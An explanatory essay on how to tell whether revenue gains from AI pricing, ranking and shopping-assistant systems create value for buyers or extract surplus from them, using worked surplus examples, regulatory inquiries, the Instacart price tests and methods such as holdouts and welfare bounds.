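# Telling value creation from surplus extraction when AI optimization raises revenue

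## What a revenue gain can come from

Many businesses now use software that learns from data to set prices, order search results, choose which products or posts each person sees, and talk to customers. Here, *optimizer* means any deployed system of this kind that picks prices, rankings, content or messages to raise a commercial measure such as revenue. Businesses tend to judge an optimizer by the revenue it adds. That revenue may come from customers who found something they like better, who paid more for what they were going to buy anyway, or who bought something they would have refused had they understood it. Two branches of economics can help tell these cases apart from outside the company: industrial organization, which studies how firms compete and set prices, and behavioral economics, which studies how people's choices depart from informed and attentive ones.

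The figures that companies publish seldom show where a revenue gain came from. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) released early findings from the documents of six firms, including Mastercard and McKinsey, that supply tools for targeting prices and sorting customers. Several of the firms said their tools raised revenue by 2 to 5%. They attributed such growth to "higher prices for their goods and more goods sold", which affect customers very differently. Several also claimed that margins, the gap between price and cost, had widened by 1 to 4%. This is a little more informative, because extra sales alone do not widen a margin, but the increase could still come from either higher prices or lower costs.

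### Value, price and surplus

*Willingness to pay* is the most a person would pay for something at the moment of choice. It often depends on need and desperation, as well as on what the person can afford, as Geoghegan, McBrien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explaining Surveillance Pricing and Other Data-Driven Pricing Practices*, a briefing from two US consumer organizations. A traveler who has just missed the last train will pay more for a taxi than the same traveler an hour earlier.

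Willingness to pay can also rest on error. In Harvard Magazine's *Controlling AI Influence Over Consumers*, Harvard law professor Oren Bar-Gill divides it into income, interest in the product, and misperception. A person's *informed valuation* is what the product would be worth to them without the misperception, if they were informed, attentive and free of the bias in question. Someone willing to pay $40 for a baldness cure that does not work has an informed valuation of zero.

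*Consumer surplus* is what buyers' purchases are worth to them minus what they pay. *Producer surplus* is what sellers receive minus the cost of supplying the units sold; unlike profit, it ignores fixed costs such as rent. *Total surplus* is the sum of the two. Gavin Sicard and Hal Singer give an example in *The Perils of Personalized Pricing* (The Sling, 2026). A grocer who breaks even at $2.50 sells a dozen eggs for $3.00 to a shopper who would have paid $3.50. Each gains 50 cents, so the sale creates $1 of total surplus. If the grocer had known the shopper's limit and charged $3.50, total surplus would still be $1, but the grocer would get all of it.

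For a whole market the same definitions read:

- consumer surplus = value of purchases to buyers − revenue
- producer surplus = revenue − cost of supply
- total surplus = value of purchases to buyers − cost of supply

Revenue enters the first two lines with opposite signs, so it cancels out of the third. It determines how buyers and sellers divide the surplus but doesn't directly affect the surplus's size. Economists ordinarily measure the value of purchases by willingness to pay. When buyers may be making mistakes, informed valuation has to be used instead, and this can completely change the answer.

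### Four sources of extra revenue

The most welcome source is a *matching gain*, surplus created because people find or receive something that suits them better. In *Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets*, Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen (2023) imagine companies offering shirts and shoes that fit each person's situation and taste, so that people buy more because they find more that they want.

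*Price extraction* is revenue gained by charging more for the same value. Geoghegan and colleagues cite a Minnesota investigation which found that prices in the retailer Target's app jumped when a customer entered the store's premises. The likely reason is that a shopper who has already arrived is less inclined to look elsewhere. The product has not changed, so the seller's extra revenue comes entirely at the buyer's expense.

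Weaker competition also raises prices. Ordinarily, a rival's offer limits what a seller can charge, however much the buyer values the product. An optimizer can raise that limit if competing sellers stop undercutting one another. The US Justice Department and private plaintiffs accused RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, of enabling this. According to Geoghegan and colleagues, landlords allegedly gave RealPage non-public rent data and received recommended rents in return. RealPage settled with the department without admitting fault. This kind of price increase harms more people than ordinary price extraction does. When rivals all raise their prices, a buyer cannot escape by switching, and people who never dealt with the first seller pay more too.

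Another source is *mistake-based revenue*, which would vanish if buyers were informed and attentive. Bar-Gill and colleagues describe two forms of it, in which people buy products of little or no value to them or pay too much for products that do have value. In a hypothetical case from FTC staff, a car dealership's kiosk tags a visitor as a first-time buyer, infers that this person knows less about the options, and promotes particular financing rates accordingly. Sellers exploited ignorance long before they had algorithms, but Bar-Gill and colleagues argue that sellers can now identify which mistake a particular customer is prone to. From a theoretical comparison of markets with and without such tailoring, they conclude that it generally helps buyers who are well informed and rational, and often harms those who are not.

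### The same $200 from three optimizers

Suppose an item costs $10 to supply and sells for $20. Forty shoppers buy it, and each values it at $30. Revenue is $800. Each buyer gains $10, so consumer surplus is $400. The seller also gains $10 on each sale, another $400, so total surplus is $800.

The seller now tries three optimizers, and each raises revenue to $1,000. Optimizer A improves the search ranking, so 10 more shoppers who value the item at $30 find it. Optimizer B raises the price to $25 and loses no buyers. Optimizer C is a chat assistant that persuades 10 more people to buy an item worth only $8 to them. In the table, "value" means informed valuation.

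| | Units sold | Price | Revenue | Change in consumer surplus | Change in producer surplus | Change in total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | $20 | $800 | – | – | – |
| A: better matching | 50 | $20 | $1,000 | +$100 | +$100 | +$200 |
| B: higher price | 40 | $25 | $1,000 | −$200 | +$200 | $0 |
| C: mistaken purchases | 50 | $20 | $1,000 | −$120 | +$100 | −$20 |

Under A, a new sale leaves the buyer and the seller each $10 better off. Under B, 40 people pay $5 more for the same thing, which moves $200 from them to the seller. Under C, each new buyer pays $20 for something worth $8 and loses $12, while the seller gains $10. Each of these sales destroys $2 of value, because the item costs $10 to supply and is worth only $8 to the buyer.

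An analyst who knows only the revenue gain therefore cannot even tell whether consumers gained or lost. By the definitions above, the change in consumer surplus equals the change in the value of purchases minus the change in revenue. Companies report revenue, but revenue figures do not show how much the value of purchases changed. That value rose by $300 under A and by $80 under C, and did not change under B.

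A revenue gain from weaker competition would look the same as B in the seller's own accounts. But if a rival with 40 identical customers used the same pricing software and also raised its price to $25, those customers would lose another $200, which would not appear in the first seller's accounts.

More detailed accounts would distinguish B, whose price and margin have both changed, but not A from C, since both show 50 sales at $20. Measuring willingness to pay would not separate A from C either. C's new buyers paid $20, so at that moment they thought the item was worth at least that much. If the assistant convinced them that it was worth $30, consumer surplus measured from willingness to pay rises by $100, as it does under A. The $120 loss appears only if surplus is measured from what the item is worth to an informed buyer.

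Real companies publish figures with this ambiguity. *Your Data, Their Profit* (Owens, 2026), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, cites Walmart's statement on an earnings call that shoppers who use its AI assistant, Sparky, spend roughly 35% more than those who do not. The gap could arise because Sparky helps shoppers find better products or because it leads them to buy things they don't need. It could also arise because heavy shoppers are more likely to use Sparky, in which case the assistant may not have caused any extra spending.

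Revenue also doesn't reflect gains or losses to people who would have spent the same anyway. Suppose better recommendations lead the original 40 shoppers to a different $20 item, no costlier to supply, which they value at $35. Revenue stays at $800 while consumer surplus rises by $200, twice the gain under A. A company that judged its optimizers by revenue would count this as a failure. If a ranking instead steered the same people to $20 items worth $25 to them, they would lose $200 in total and revenue would still be $800.

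Higher profit also doesn't show whether consumers are better or worse off. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which consumers delegate their shopping to an AI agent. Whether the agent can raise both the platform's profit and aggregate consumer surplus depends on the selection of products on the platform. Even when consumers gain in aggregate, some types of consumer may lose.

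### When extraction is wasteful and when it is not

Optimizer B costs buyers $200, but total surplus stays at $800. Economists call this a transfer and reserve the word "inefficient" for a fall in total surplus. A high price usually causes such a fall by preventing sales that were worth making. Kaplow (2011), in *On the Choice of Welfare Standards in Competition Law*, defines the resulting *deadweight loss* as buyers' valuations minus the cost of supply for the units that go unsold because the price is too high, so there is none if nobody stops buying.

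Most price rises also drive away some buyers. Suppose five of the 40 shoppers had valued the item at $24 and don't buy it at $25. Revenue still rises to $875, but each lost sale destroys $14 of surplus ($24 of value less $10 of cost), or $70 in all. The loss per sale is that large because the item already sold at twice its cost. If the price had instead risen from $11 to $12, each lost sale would have destroyed less than $2 of surplus, because the departing buyers would have valued the item at little more than it cost to supply. Kaplow explains that a small increase from a competitive price takes a good deal from consumers but barely reduces total surplus. The same increase reduces total surplus much more when the markup (price minus the cost of supplying one more unit) is already high.

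Extraction can even accompany a rise in total surplus, if the seller charges different people different prices. Zhang (2026), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Z. John Zhang*, given at the same Senate hearing as Owens's, describes a customer who would pay $4 for a product that costs $2 to make and sells for $5. No sale takes place, and $2 of potential surplus goes to waste. A seller who could offer this customer a lower price, while charging others more, would recover it. (A theorem in economics holds that separate prices for separate groups can beat a single price on total surplus only if they increase the quantity sold.)

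Sicard and Singer reply that the recovered surplus need not reach the new customer. Someone who would pay at most $2.65 for eggs, and is charged $2.65, is no better off than without the eggs. Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the technology trade association CCIA, responds in *Personalized Pricing Is Good, Actually* (2026) that sellers can only guess at willingness to pay, and that a shop that guesses too high loses the sale to a competitor. Sicard and Singer are right about a seller with perfect information and no effective rival, and Wagener is right about a grocer with thin margins and a nearby competitor. How much of the surplus buyers keep therefore has to be measured in each market.

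In *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*, published by Microeconomic Insights, Nicholas Buchholz and four other economists summarize their 2025 study of Liftago, a ride-hailing platform in Prague where taxi drivers bid for each trip. They used 1.9 million ride requests to estimate how riders weigh price against waiting time, then simulated other ways of setting fares. In the simulation where the platform set a single price for each trip instead of taking bids, its profit nearly tripled and riders' consumer surplus fell by about a third. The platform extracted surplus from riders, but much was also wasted because the share of requests that ended in a ride dropped from 62.6% to 47.1%.

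Next they let the platform tailor its prices to each rider. Compared with the single price, this raised the platform's profit by about 8%, reduced riders' surplus by 2 to 3%, and raised total surplus, including drivers', by about 5%, partly because more trips took place. About 62.5% of riders gained, while those least sensitive to price and waiting lost about half their surplus. This second step was therefore efficient, although it extracted surplus from riders as a group. It looks so benign partly because it is being compared with a single price that had already caused most of the harm.

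In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra report field experiments with one company. Personalized prices raised expected profit by 19% over the best single price but cut total consumer surplus by 23%, even though more than 60% of customers paid less.

An efficiency gain in one market can also hide a loss in another. In *Monopolistic personalized pricing with a data advantage and cross-market harm*, Matsushima (2026) models two monopolists whose customers buy from both out of one budget. When the firm with better data personalizes its prices and sells more, its customers have less left to spend with the other firm. If budgets are tight enough, total surplus across the two markets falls.

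### Whether a transfer counts as harm

Hovenkamp (2017), in *Antitrust Policy and Inequality of Wealth*, uses the example of a merger that costs consumers $100 million and saves the merging firms $120 million, none of which they pass on. Whether the merger is an improvement depends on the standard used. It raises total surplus by $20 million but lowers consumer surplus by $100 million, because consumer surplus doesn't include the firms' savings.

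Those who favor total surplus still think distribution matters. One of their arguments is that sellers' gains count too, since, as Ken Heyer observes in a paper for the U.S. Department of Justice, producers are also consumers of other things. Kaplow makes the stronger argument that blocking an efficient practice to help buyers wastes surplus, whereas taxes and benefits can achieve the same redistribution at lower cost and leave both sides better off. Kaplow concedes that the owners of firms are richer on average than consumers, but would leave that to the tax system.

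Pittman (2007), in *Consumer Surplus as the Appropriate Standard for Antitrust Enforcement*, doubts that the tax system will compensate the losers. In the United States in 2004, the wealthiest 1% of families held slightly more than a third of net worth and the bottom half held 2.5%, so money that moves from customers to the owners of large firms mostly goes from poorer people to richer ones. Pittman remarks that the possibility of compensating the losers "does not pay the rent." This is a good argument where governments do not in fact compensate anyone, but it depends on who the buyers are, and personalized prices can reverse it. Zhang argues that a uniform price tends to favor richer customers, who would have paid more, over poorer ones, who may not buy at all. Dubé and Misra likewise find that personalized pricing can raise overall welfare if the measure of welfare gives weight to equality.

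Consumer advocates often object for reasons that have little to do with who is richer. Owens, who heads the think tank Groundwork Collaborative, appeals to fair pricing and considers it wrong in itself to try to charge each buyer the most they would pay. In a statement on personalized pricing, Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports said that nobody should pay more for groceries because a company knows their income or what they search for online. Sicard and Singer add the loss of privacy, a harm to buyers that ordinary calculations of surplus leave out. Showing that total surplus rose does not answer any of these objections.

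Of the three optimizers, only B divides the two camps. A raises both consumer surplus and total surplus, and C lowers both, but B is a neutral transfer to one camp and a $200 harm to the other, which is a good reason to report the two surpluses separately. Hovenkamp prefers the consumer standard largely because it is easy to apply, since a court need only ask whether output has fallen. That popular shortcut would miss the consumer harm from B, which leaves output at 40 units, and from C, which raises it to 50. It suits cartels and mergers, where power over price usually reduces sales, but not an optimizer that makes its money by selling people more of what they misjudge.

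## Choosing the comparison and getting data from outside the firm

A gain or loss in consumer surplus is always relative to a *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the optimizer or with a different one, such as the one it replaced or one built to serve users. The choice of counterfactual can turn a gain into a loss. Suppose shoppers on a retail site get $100 of consumer surplus a day when products appear in alphabetical order, $160 under the site's old ranking, $150 under a new ranking tuned for revenue, and $190 under a ranking tuned to what suits them. Their daily surplus under the new ranking is $50 higher than with alphabetical order, but $10 lower than under the old ranking and $40 lower than under the ranking tuned to what suits them.

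A company defending its product has a reason to prefer the comparison with alphabetical order. The old ranking is a better benchmark for deciding whether to undo an update. Comparison with a ranking built for users shows what shoppers give up so that the company can earn more. Usually nobody has deployed such a ranking, so the assessor has to simulate it or persuade a company to try it.

The effect of banning a practice depends on what the company would do instead, which may differ from what it did before. A seller that can no longer personalize prices will pick a new uniform price, perhaps using what it learned from personalizing. In the Prague taxi simulations, a ban on personalized fares would have helped riders very little if the platform had switched to a single price, but much more if it had gone back to drivers' bids.

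The length of the comparison period also matters, because sales show up at once, while returns, canceled subscriptions and rivals' price changes can take months. A short window also counts purchases that people would have made a little later anyway. It can also miss real gains. For example, Amazon's shopping assistant can buy a product automatically once the price falls to a level the customer has chosen, and Amazon keeps these requests open for six months.

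The assessor also has to decide whose gains and losses to count. On a marketplace, a new ranking may bring one seller a sale that another seller on the same site would have made. Workers are affected when similar software sets their pay, which is why the bills in Congress and Colorado described in Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) covered wages as well as prices. People who never use an optimizer can lose too, for instance if it leads a store to raise prices for everyone.

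### How company figures mislead

The simplest comparison is with the same company's earlier sales. Amazon renamed its AI shopping assistant, Rufus, as Alexa for Shopping in May 2026. Amazon (2026) reported that North American sales had grown 16% from a year earlier in the quarter that included the change. That growth fell to 6% in the next quarter. Much of the swing came from Prime Day, an annual sale that took place in the third quarter in 2025 but mostly in the second in 2026. In its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) estimated that the shift had reduced the whole company's growth by about four percentage points. Someone with only the sales figures might wrongly attribute the whole swing to the assistant.

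A better method is to take the change where the optimizer was introduced and subtract the change in a similar place that did not get it. If sales rise by 9% in regions where an assistant launches and by 6% in regions still waiting for it, the estimated effect is three percentage points. This assumes that sales in both sets of regions would otherwise have grown at the same rate. A big promotion held in only one set would bias the estimate.

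Companies often compare users with non-users instead. In its second-quarter 2026 results, Amazon said that US customers who use Alexa for Shopping spend on average over 40% more per order than those who don't. Like Walmart's figure for Sparky, this may only show that heavy shoppers are more likely to use the assistant. Imagine 1,000 shoppers who each place one order. Half spend $100 and half spend $40, whether or not they use the assistant.

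| | Shoppers spending $100 | Shoppers spending $40 | Average order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the assistant | 300 | 100 | $85 |
| Don't use it | 200 | 400 | $60 |

Users of the assistant spend 42% more per order than non-users, although the assistant has not changed what anyone spends. The people who chose to use it already differed from those who did not, which economists call *selection bias*.

Selection may explain some of the higher purchase rate among shoppers who use Amazon's Rufus assistant. The data vendor Sensor Tower found that Rufus users were 2.74 times as likely to buy, and interpreted this as a sign that they already intended to. Even heavy users temporarily abandoned Rufus during Amazon's Big Spring Sale, which suggests that use depends on the kind of shopping people are doing. Amazon's own figure was much lower, with users over 60% more likely to buy on the shopping trip in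 which they used Rufus. The gap suggests that the result depends heavily on which shoppers and visits the analyst counts.

A per-order figure also doesn't show whether total sales rose. An assistant that helped people combine two $40 orders into one $80 order would double the average order without increasing sales. Journalists tend to drop these qualifications. For example, *AI shopping agent drives 40% larger baskets, Walmart reveals* (Best, 2026) presented Walmart's latest figure for Sparky as an increase that the assistant had caused.

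Amazon has also estimated that Rufus produced nearly $12 billion in "incremental" annualized sales for 2025, according to Modern Retail (2026). "Incremental" should mean sales that would not have happened otherwise, so the estimate depends on what shoppers would have bought without Rufus. ChannelX's *Amazon Rufus on track for $10 billion in sales* (2025) reports that an earlier version of the figure used a seven-day rolling attribution. Such methods credit a tool with purchases that people make within a set number of days of using it. But a shopper who asks about blenders on Monday and buys one on Thursday may have already planned to buy a blender. Unless Amazon subtracted such purchases, its total is too high.

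### What a holdout would add

A *holdout* is a randomly chosen group that a company keeps off the optimizer to measure its effect. Amazon could withhold the assistant from 1% of its customers for six months and compare their total spending with everyone else's. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the assistant had more than 400 million users in a year. A 1% holdout would therefore include about four million people who would otherwise have used it, enough to detect even a small effect.

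The comparison has to include everyone who was free to use the assistant, whether or not they did, because chance assigned people to that group and they assigned themselves to the smaller group of users. In the example above, both groups would average $70 per order and the 42% gap would disappear. Suppose instead that those with access averaged $72. If the assistant affects only the people who use it, then:

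effect per user = (average with access − average in the holdout) ÷ share who use it = ($72 − $70) ÷ 0.4 = $5

A holdout can still mislead if the assistant affects the people in it. If users of the assistant buy up a discounted item, shoppers in the holdout find it sold out and spend less, which makes the assistant look better than it is. Even a perfect estimate of $5 would measure only revenue. To learn whether shoppers gained, Amazon would also have to compare what the two groups bought, what they paid for each item and how much they returned.

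### What outsiders can collect

Only the company can run that holdout, but outsiders can compare the prices shoppers are shown. In September 2025, Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and the nonprofit newsroom More Perfect Union tested prices on Instacart, a US platform for grocery delivery and pickup. In each of five tests, volunteers added the same 18 to 20 items from the same store to their carts at the same time and sent in screenshots without buying anything. The tests covered three Safeway stores and two Target stores. Of 437 participants, 193 submitted files complete enough to use.

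About 74% of the items had more than one price, and some had five. When an item's price varied, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. At a Safeway in Seattle, the same basket cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93, depending on the shopper. Most shoppers fell into groups whose members saw identical prices for every item, which suggests deliberate assignment.

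Shoppers' age, race, gender, income and history with Instacart did not explain the price differences. This fits Instacart's statement that it assigned customers to price tests at random and used no personal data, although with 193 people spread over five baskets, the researchers could have missed a modest link. Instacart said ten retailers took part. Target was not among them, but Instacart copied Target's public prices, added its own charge, and tested how large that charge should be.

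The most quoted result was that a household of four could face a "cost swing" of about $1,200 a year. Groundwork Collaborative calculated this by multiplying Instacart's estimate of what such a household spends by the average variation in basket totals, about 7%. In the five tests, the highest total exceeded the lowest by 4% to 8%, so $1,200 is roughly the gap between a household that always gets the highest prices and one that always gets the lowest. If Instacart did assign prices at random in short tests, few households would stay at either extreme for a year.

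The harm to shoppers as a group depends on how the average test price compares with the price they would have seen without the tests, which nobody outside Instacart knows. Instacart said most customers see the standard price. At the Seattle Safeway, 62% of shoppers saw Wheat Thins at $4.89, the highest of four prices, and the average price was $4.73. If $4.89 was the standard price, the test made them slightly cheaper on average. At a Target in Ohio, nearly 63% of shoppers got one of the two lowest basket totals, so the tests there may have raised the average price.

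The test also can't be used to estimate demand, because the volunteers bought nothing and so there is no data on quantities. For example, every shopper at a Washington, D.C., Safeway could buy a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price varied from $5.29 to $5.59. If Instacart set the original prices at random, it could use its sales records to count how many people buy ketchup because a discount looks bigger, which is a direct measure of mistake-based revenue.

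Fortune (2025) reported that Instacart ended the price tests that December. The investigation therefore changed a large company's practice using only screenshots. But it did not establish how much shoppers had lost, and retailers can still use what they learned from the tests when they set a single price for everyone.

Researchers can find out whether an optimizer responds to a particular customer trait by programming test accounts to behave like different kinds of customer and recording what each one sees. ABC News' *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing* (2026) recounts a hypothetical case from FTC staff in which a shopper profiled as a new parent sees more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of results. To test for this, researchers could run two accounts that behave identically, except that one first browses for diapers. They would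 need many such pairs, along with pairs in which neither account browses for diapers, because random price tests like Instacart's also produce differences between accounts.

Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025), in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms*, point out that programmed accounts imitate real people imperfectly, especially beyond the first few interactions. Sites may also block them, forbid them in their terms of service, or demand a phone number for each one. A more basic limitation for measuring welfare is that programmed accounts have no preferences, so they can show that new parents see more expensive thermometers but not whether those thermometers suit the parents better.

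Researchers can study real people's preferences by asking volunteers to donate their browsing records, usually through a browser extension that logs what they see. If the extension also logs purchases, researchers learn which products each person could choose from, at what prices, and which one they bought. Without a company's help, this is the closest outsiders can get to the data they need to estimate demand. Harpenau and colleagues warn that volunteers may not be typical and that unobserved differences between them make it hard to tell why two people saw different things. Browser extensions also miss what people do in phone apps.

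Payment-card records cover far more people, follow them for years, and include their spending with rival sellers. Researchers could use them to check whether a store's extra revenue came from its competitors. But a card record typically gives only the merchant, the date and the total, so researchers can't tell whether a customer paid higher prices or bought more. This matters less for subscriptions, where a single product has a known monthly price. Economists have used card replacements, which interrupt automatic payments, to estimate how many subscribers keep paying through inattention. Records of who uses an optimizer can be as scarce as records of spending. Researchers studying rental software, for example, had to work out by hand which buildings used it.

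### What courts and regulators can obtain

Companies constantly run experiments on their customers, and lawsuits sometimes make the results public. In 2023 the FTC sued Amazon over Prime, its paid membership program, alleging that the company enrolled people without their consent and made it hard to cancel. According to the complaint, shoppers at checkout had trouble finding the option to buy without joining. The FTC also alleged that Amazon's leaders slowed or rejected changes that would have made canceling easier, because those changes hurt earnings. Companies usually learn how a design change affects earnings by testing it on customers.

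These tests can give an assessor better evidence than anything outsiders could collect. Suppose a company shows its usual sign-up page to half its shoppers and a clearer page to the rest, and 10 in 100 join from the usual page but only 7 in 100 from the clearer one. The product and the price are the same, so about three in ten of the usual sign-ups depended on the usual page being less clear. Some of those people may have been happy with their membership, so three in ten is an upper estimate of the share who joined because the page was less clear and lost by it.

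Court files are biased too. Lawyers select documents that help prove a violation, companies get sensitive numbers redacted, and only companies that someone sues appear. Settlements also end cases before all the evidence is presented. Amazon settled the Prime case for $2.5 billion in September 2025, days after the trial began. eMarketer's *Amazon’s Q3 results highlight AI’s growing influence across the organization* mentions this cost in its account of that quarter's earnings.

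Regulators can get data from companies without a lawsuit. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the commission order companies to answer questions and hand over documents even if it does not suspect them of anything. In 2024, after a 5–0 vote, the FTC sent such orders to eight companies about "surveillance pricing", its term at the time for prices based on personal data (Alston & Bird, 2026). Its early findings were that the companies' tools could use a shopper's location, browsing history and how long items had sat in a cart, and that the companies had at least 250 clients.

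These findings, published in January 2025, describe what the tools can do. Staff illustrated the practices with hypothetical cases and did not estimate what any shopper paid as a result, partly because the orders went to suppliers of pricing tools, while the retailers that use the tools hold most of the price and sales records. Ordering retailers to provide the results of their own price experiments could produce excellent data on welfare, but the Trump administration has shelved the inquiry, according to Groundwork Collaborative.

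### Disclosure rules and research access in late 2026

The FTC has since turned to disclosure. On August 19, 2026, it proposed a policy statement on personalized pricing, which it defines as using personal data to set prices based on what a company believes an individual is willing to spend. The FTC acknowledges that it has no authority to ban the practice in all circumstances. It argues that shoppers expect a listed price to be the same for everyone, so a company that secretly personalizes prices may be deceiving them. It also argues that collecting or using personal data for this purpose without disclosure could itself break the law.

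Under the proposal, a company would have to disclose that a price is personalized, the basis for personalizing it, and the type of data used. WilmerHale's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026) quotes an example that would probably suffice: a notice that the price reflects the customer's estimated willingness to pay, based on earlier purchases through the same account. The comment period ran until September 25 (DLA Piper, *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing*, 2026). The policy was still a proposal in mid-October (Durbin and D'Innocenzio, *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools*, 2026).

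A New York disclosure law already requires many companies to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." A shopper who reads this does not learn which data the company used or whether it raised or lowered the price. The FTC's version would be more informative, because a company that admits to pricing by willingness to pay has admitted to attempting price extraction. But neither notice includes the price other people see, and neither rule requires companies to publish sales data. Both rules apply only when a company uses personal data, so random tests like those Instacart described would not trigger them.

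Researchers can still use notices to choose which products to examine. The FTC suggests that informed shoppers might avoid higher personalized prices by using a private browsing session. For a product that carries the notice, a researcher could compare the price in a private session with the price shown to logged-in customers. Maryland, New Jersey and Connecticut have recently limited the use of shoppers' personal data in pricing, so researchers can also compare price changes there with those in neighboring states, much as they would compare regions with and without a new assistant.

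Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act is the most promising legal route for independent researchers to measure welfare. It lets them apply through a national regulator for internal data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Amazon's marketplace. Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, and publish their results free of charge. The detailed rules, which took effect in October 2025, give examples of data that researchers can request, including the results of experiments on users and the prices, quantities and characteristics of goods. A researcher could use these data to estimate demand and see how an optimizer changed what people bought.

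Access is limited to research on "systemic risks" in the EU, so an economist studying prices would have to present the project as a study of risks to consumer protection. Platforms can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets. The rule does not cover smaller companies or platforms like Instacart that serve only North America. Harpenau and colleagues note that researchers who get data from a platform must either trust that it matches what users saw or find a way to check. Test accounts and donated browsing records work well for that check, even where they are too limited to measure welfare by themselves.

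## First checks: prices, quantities and what happens after the purchase

With a fair comparison in hand, ideally between randomly chosen groups with and without the optimizer, an assessor can learn a lot before estimating anyone's demand. The first step is to split revenue into parts:

revenue = visitors × conversion rate × items per buyer × average price per item

The *conversion rate* is the share of visitors who buy. Suppose a site gets 10,000 visitors whether or not it uses an optimizer. The optimizer raises the conversion rate from 4% to 4.4%, items per buyer from 2 to 2.1, and the average price from $10 to $10.50. Revenue rises from $8,000 to $9,702, or 21%. Roughly half of that growth comes from extra buyers, a quarter from more items per buyer, and a quarter from higher prices.

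The average price can rise because the same items cost more or because shoppers chose more expensive items. To find out which, the assessor can add up what the items people bought without the optimizer would cost at the new prices. If the total equals what those people paid, the average rose because shoppers chose more expensive items.

| Pattern | Sources it suggests | Other possible explanations |
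|---|---|---|
| The same items cost more, and sales hold steady or fall | Price extraction or weaker competition | Higher costs |
| More people buy at unchanged prices | Matching gains or mistaken purchases | Sales taken from rivals or from later months |
| Each buyer spends more at unchanged prices | Matching gains, or steering toward expensive or unneeded items | Two small orders combined into one |
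| The same items cost less, and more people buy | Lower costs or discounts for hesitant customers | New fees, or higher prices on other items |

Averages can mislead when the mix of buyers changes. If 100 people spend $30 each and the optimizer attracts 20 more who spend $12, average spending per buyer falls to $27 although nobody is spending less.

### A bound on what consumers gain or lose

When a price changes, two prices and two quantities are enough to put limits on the change in consumer surplus. Let p0 and q0 be the price and the quantity sold without the optimizer, and p1 and q1 the same figures with it. If demand itself has not shifted, then:

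q0(p0 − p1) ≤ change in consumer surplus ≤ q1(p0 − p1)

The lower limit holds because buyers could have kept buying the old quantity at the new price, which would have changed their surplus by q0(p0 − p1). If they chose a different quantity, it must have suited them at least as well. The upper limit holds because buyers could have bought the new quantity at the old price, which would have given them q1(p0 − p1) less surplus than they have now. They chose the old quantity, so their old surplus was at least that high, and they cannot have gained more than q1(p0 − p1).

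In the earlier example, the price rose from $20 to $25 and sales fell from 40 to 35. Consumers therefore lost between $175 (35 × $5) and $200 (40 × $5). The true loss was $195, because 35 buyers each paid $5 more and the five who left each lost $4, having valued the item at $24. An outsider could not know the $24 valuation, but could still place the loss within a $25 range.

Kang and Vasserman (2022) point out in *Robust Bounds for Welfare Analysis* that these limits hold for any downward-sloping demand curve and require no assumptions about supply. But the limits can be far apart, since the gap between them equals the price change times the quantity change. If a price cut from $25 to $15 triples sales from 20 to 60, consumers gained between $200 and $600.

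Many economists fill the gap between the two observed points with a straight line. In the example above this gives a loss of $187.50, which is too low because all five departing buyers stayed until the price passed $24. Kang and Vasserman show that a straight line gives the largest possible loss if demand is convex, meaning that each further dollar on the price drives away fewer buyers than the last. Here the later dollars drove away more buyers. The published version, *Robustness Measures for Welfare Analysis* (Kang and Vasserman, 2025), measures how far the true curve would have to depart from a standard shape to overturn a conclusion.

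Bounding total surplus requires some knowledge of costs. If the item costs $10 to supply, producer surplus rises from $400 to $525, so total surplus falls by between $50 and $75. For outsiders who don't know costs, *Robust Welfare under Imperfect Competition* (von Beringe and Whitmeyer, 2025) derives bounds for the case of a tax change, using a plausible range for sellers' market power and another for how much of the tax sellers pass on to buyers.

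### Why persuasion breaks the bound

The derivation assumes that people value the product the same with or without the optimizer, and that they value it correctly. Suppose a seller cuts the price from $20 to $18 and also introduces a chat assistant, which persuades 20 more people to buy the product, though it is worth only $8 to them. Sales rise from 40 to 60, and the formula gives a consumer gain of $80 to $120. But the original 40 buyers gain $2 each, or $80, and the 20 new ones lose $10 each, or $200, so consumers as a group are $120 worse off.

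The formula can also underestimate how much consumers gain. If the 20 new buyers had come from a better search ranking and valued the item at $30, consumers would have gained $320, far above the upper limit. When prices don't change, as with optimizers A and C in the earlier example, both limits are zero, although consumers gained under A and lost under C.

A holdout can show that the assistant caused the 20 extra sales, but it does not solve this problem, because those sales are themselves a shift in demand. The formula sometimes shows that demand has shifted. If the price rises from $20 to $25 and sales rise from 40 to 50, the lower limit is −$200 and the upper limit is −$250, which is impossible because the lower limit is above the upper one. When price and quantity rise together in a randomized comparison, the optimizer must have changed what people know, see or want.

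Economists have long disagreed about how to judge such changes, though neither of the two papers below treats extra sales as proof of a gain. Dixit and Norman, in *Advertising and Welfare*, studied advertising that changes tastes and concluded that in many plausible circumstances a small amount of it benefits society only if it is profitable, but that profit does not guarantee a benefit. They also found that markets produce too much of it, even judged by the tastes people have after seeing the ads. Shapiro (1980), in *Advertising and Welfare*, replied that they had overlooked a gain that arises when there is more than one consumer, because advertising can move products to the people who now value them most.

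### The output test for price discrimination

When a seller replaces a single price with separate ones, another quick check is whether output rose. If every buyer costs the same to serve, total surplus cannot rise unless output does, by the theorem mentioned earlier. Schmalensee (1980) established an early version of the theorem in *Output and welfare implications of monopolistic third-degree price discrimination*, and Hal Varian generalized it in 1985.

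LibreTexts' *Welfare Effects*, an online textbook chapter, shows that charging buyers different prices can match the surplus from a single price only by selling more units. If buyers could resell to one another, someone who bought an item for $16 and values it at $17 could sell it to someone who values it at $26 but was quoted $28, and both would gain. Such trades would continue until everyone faced the same price, so the same number of units creates more surplus at a single price.

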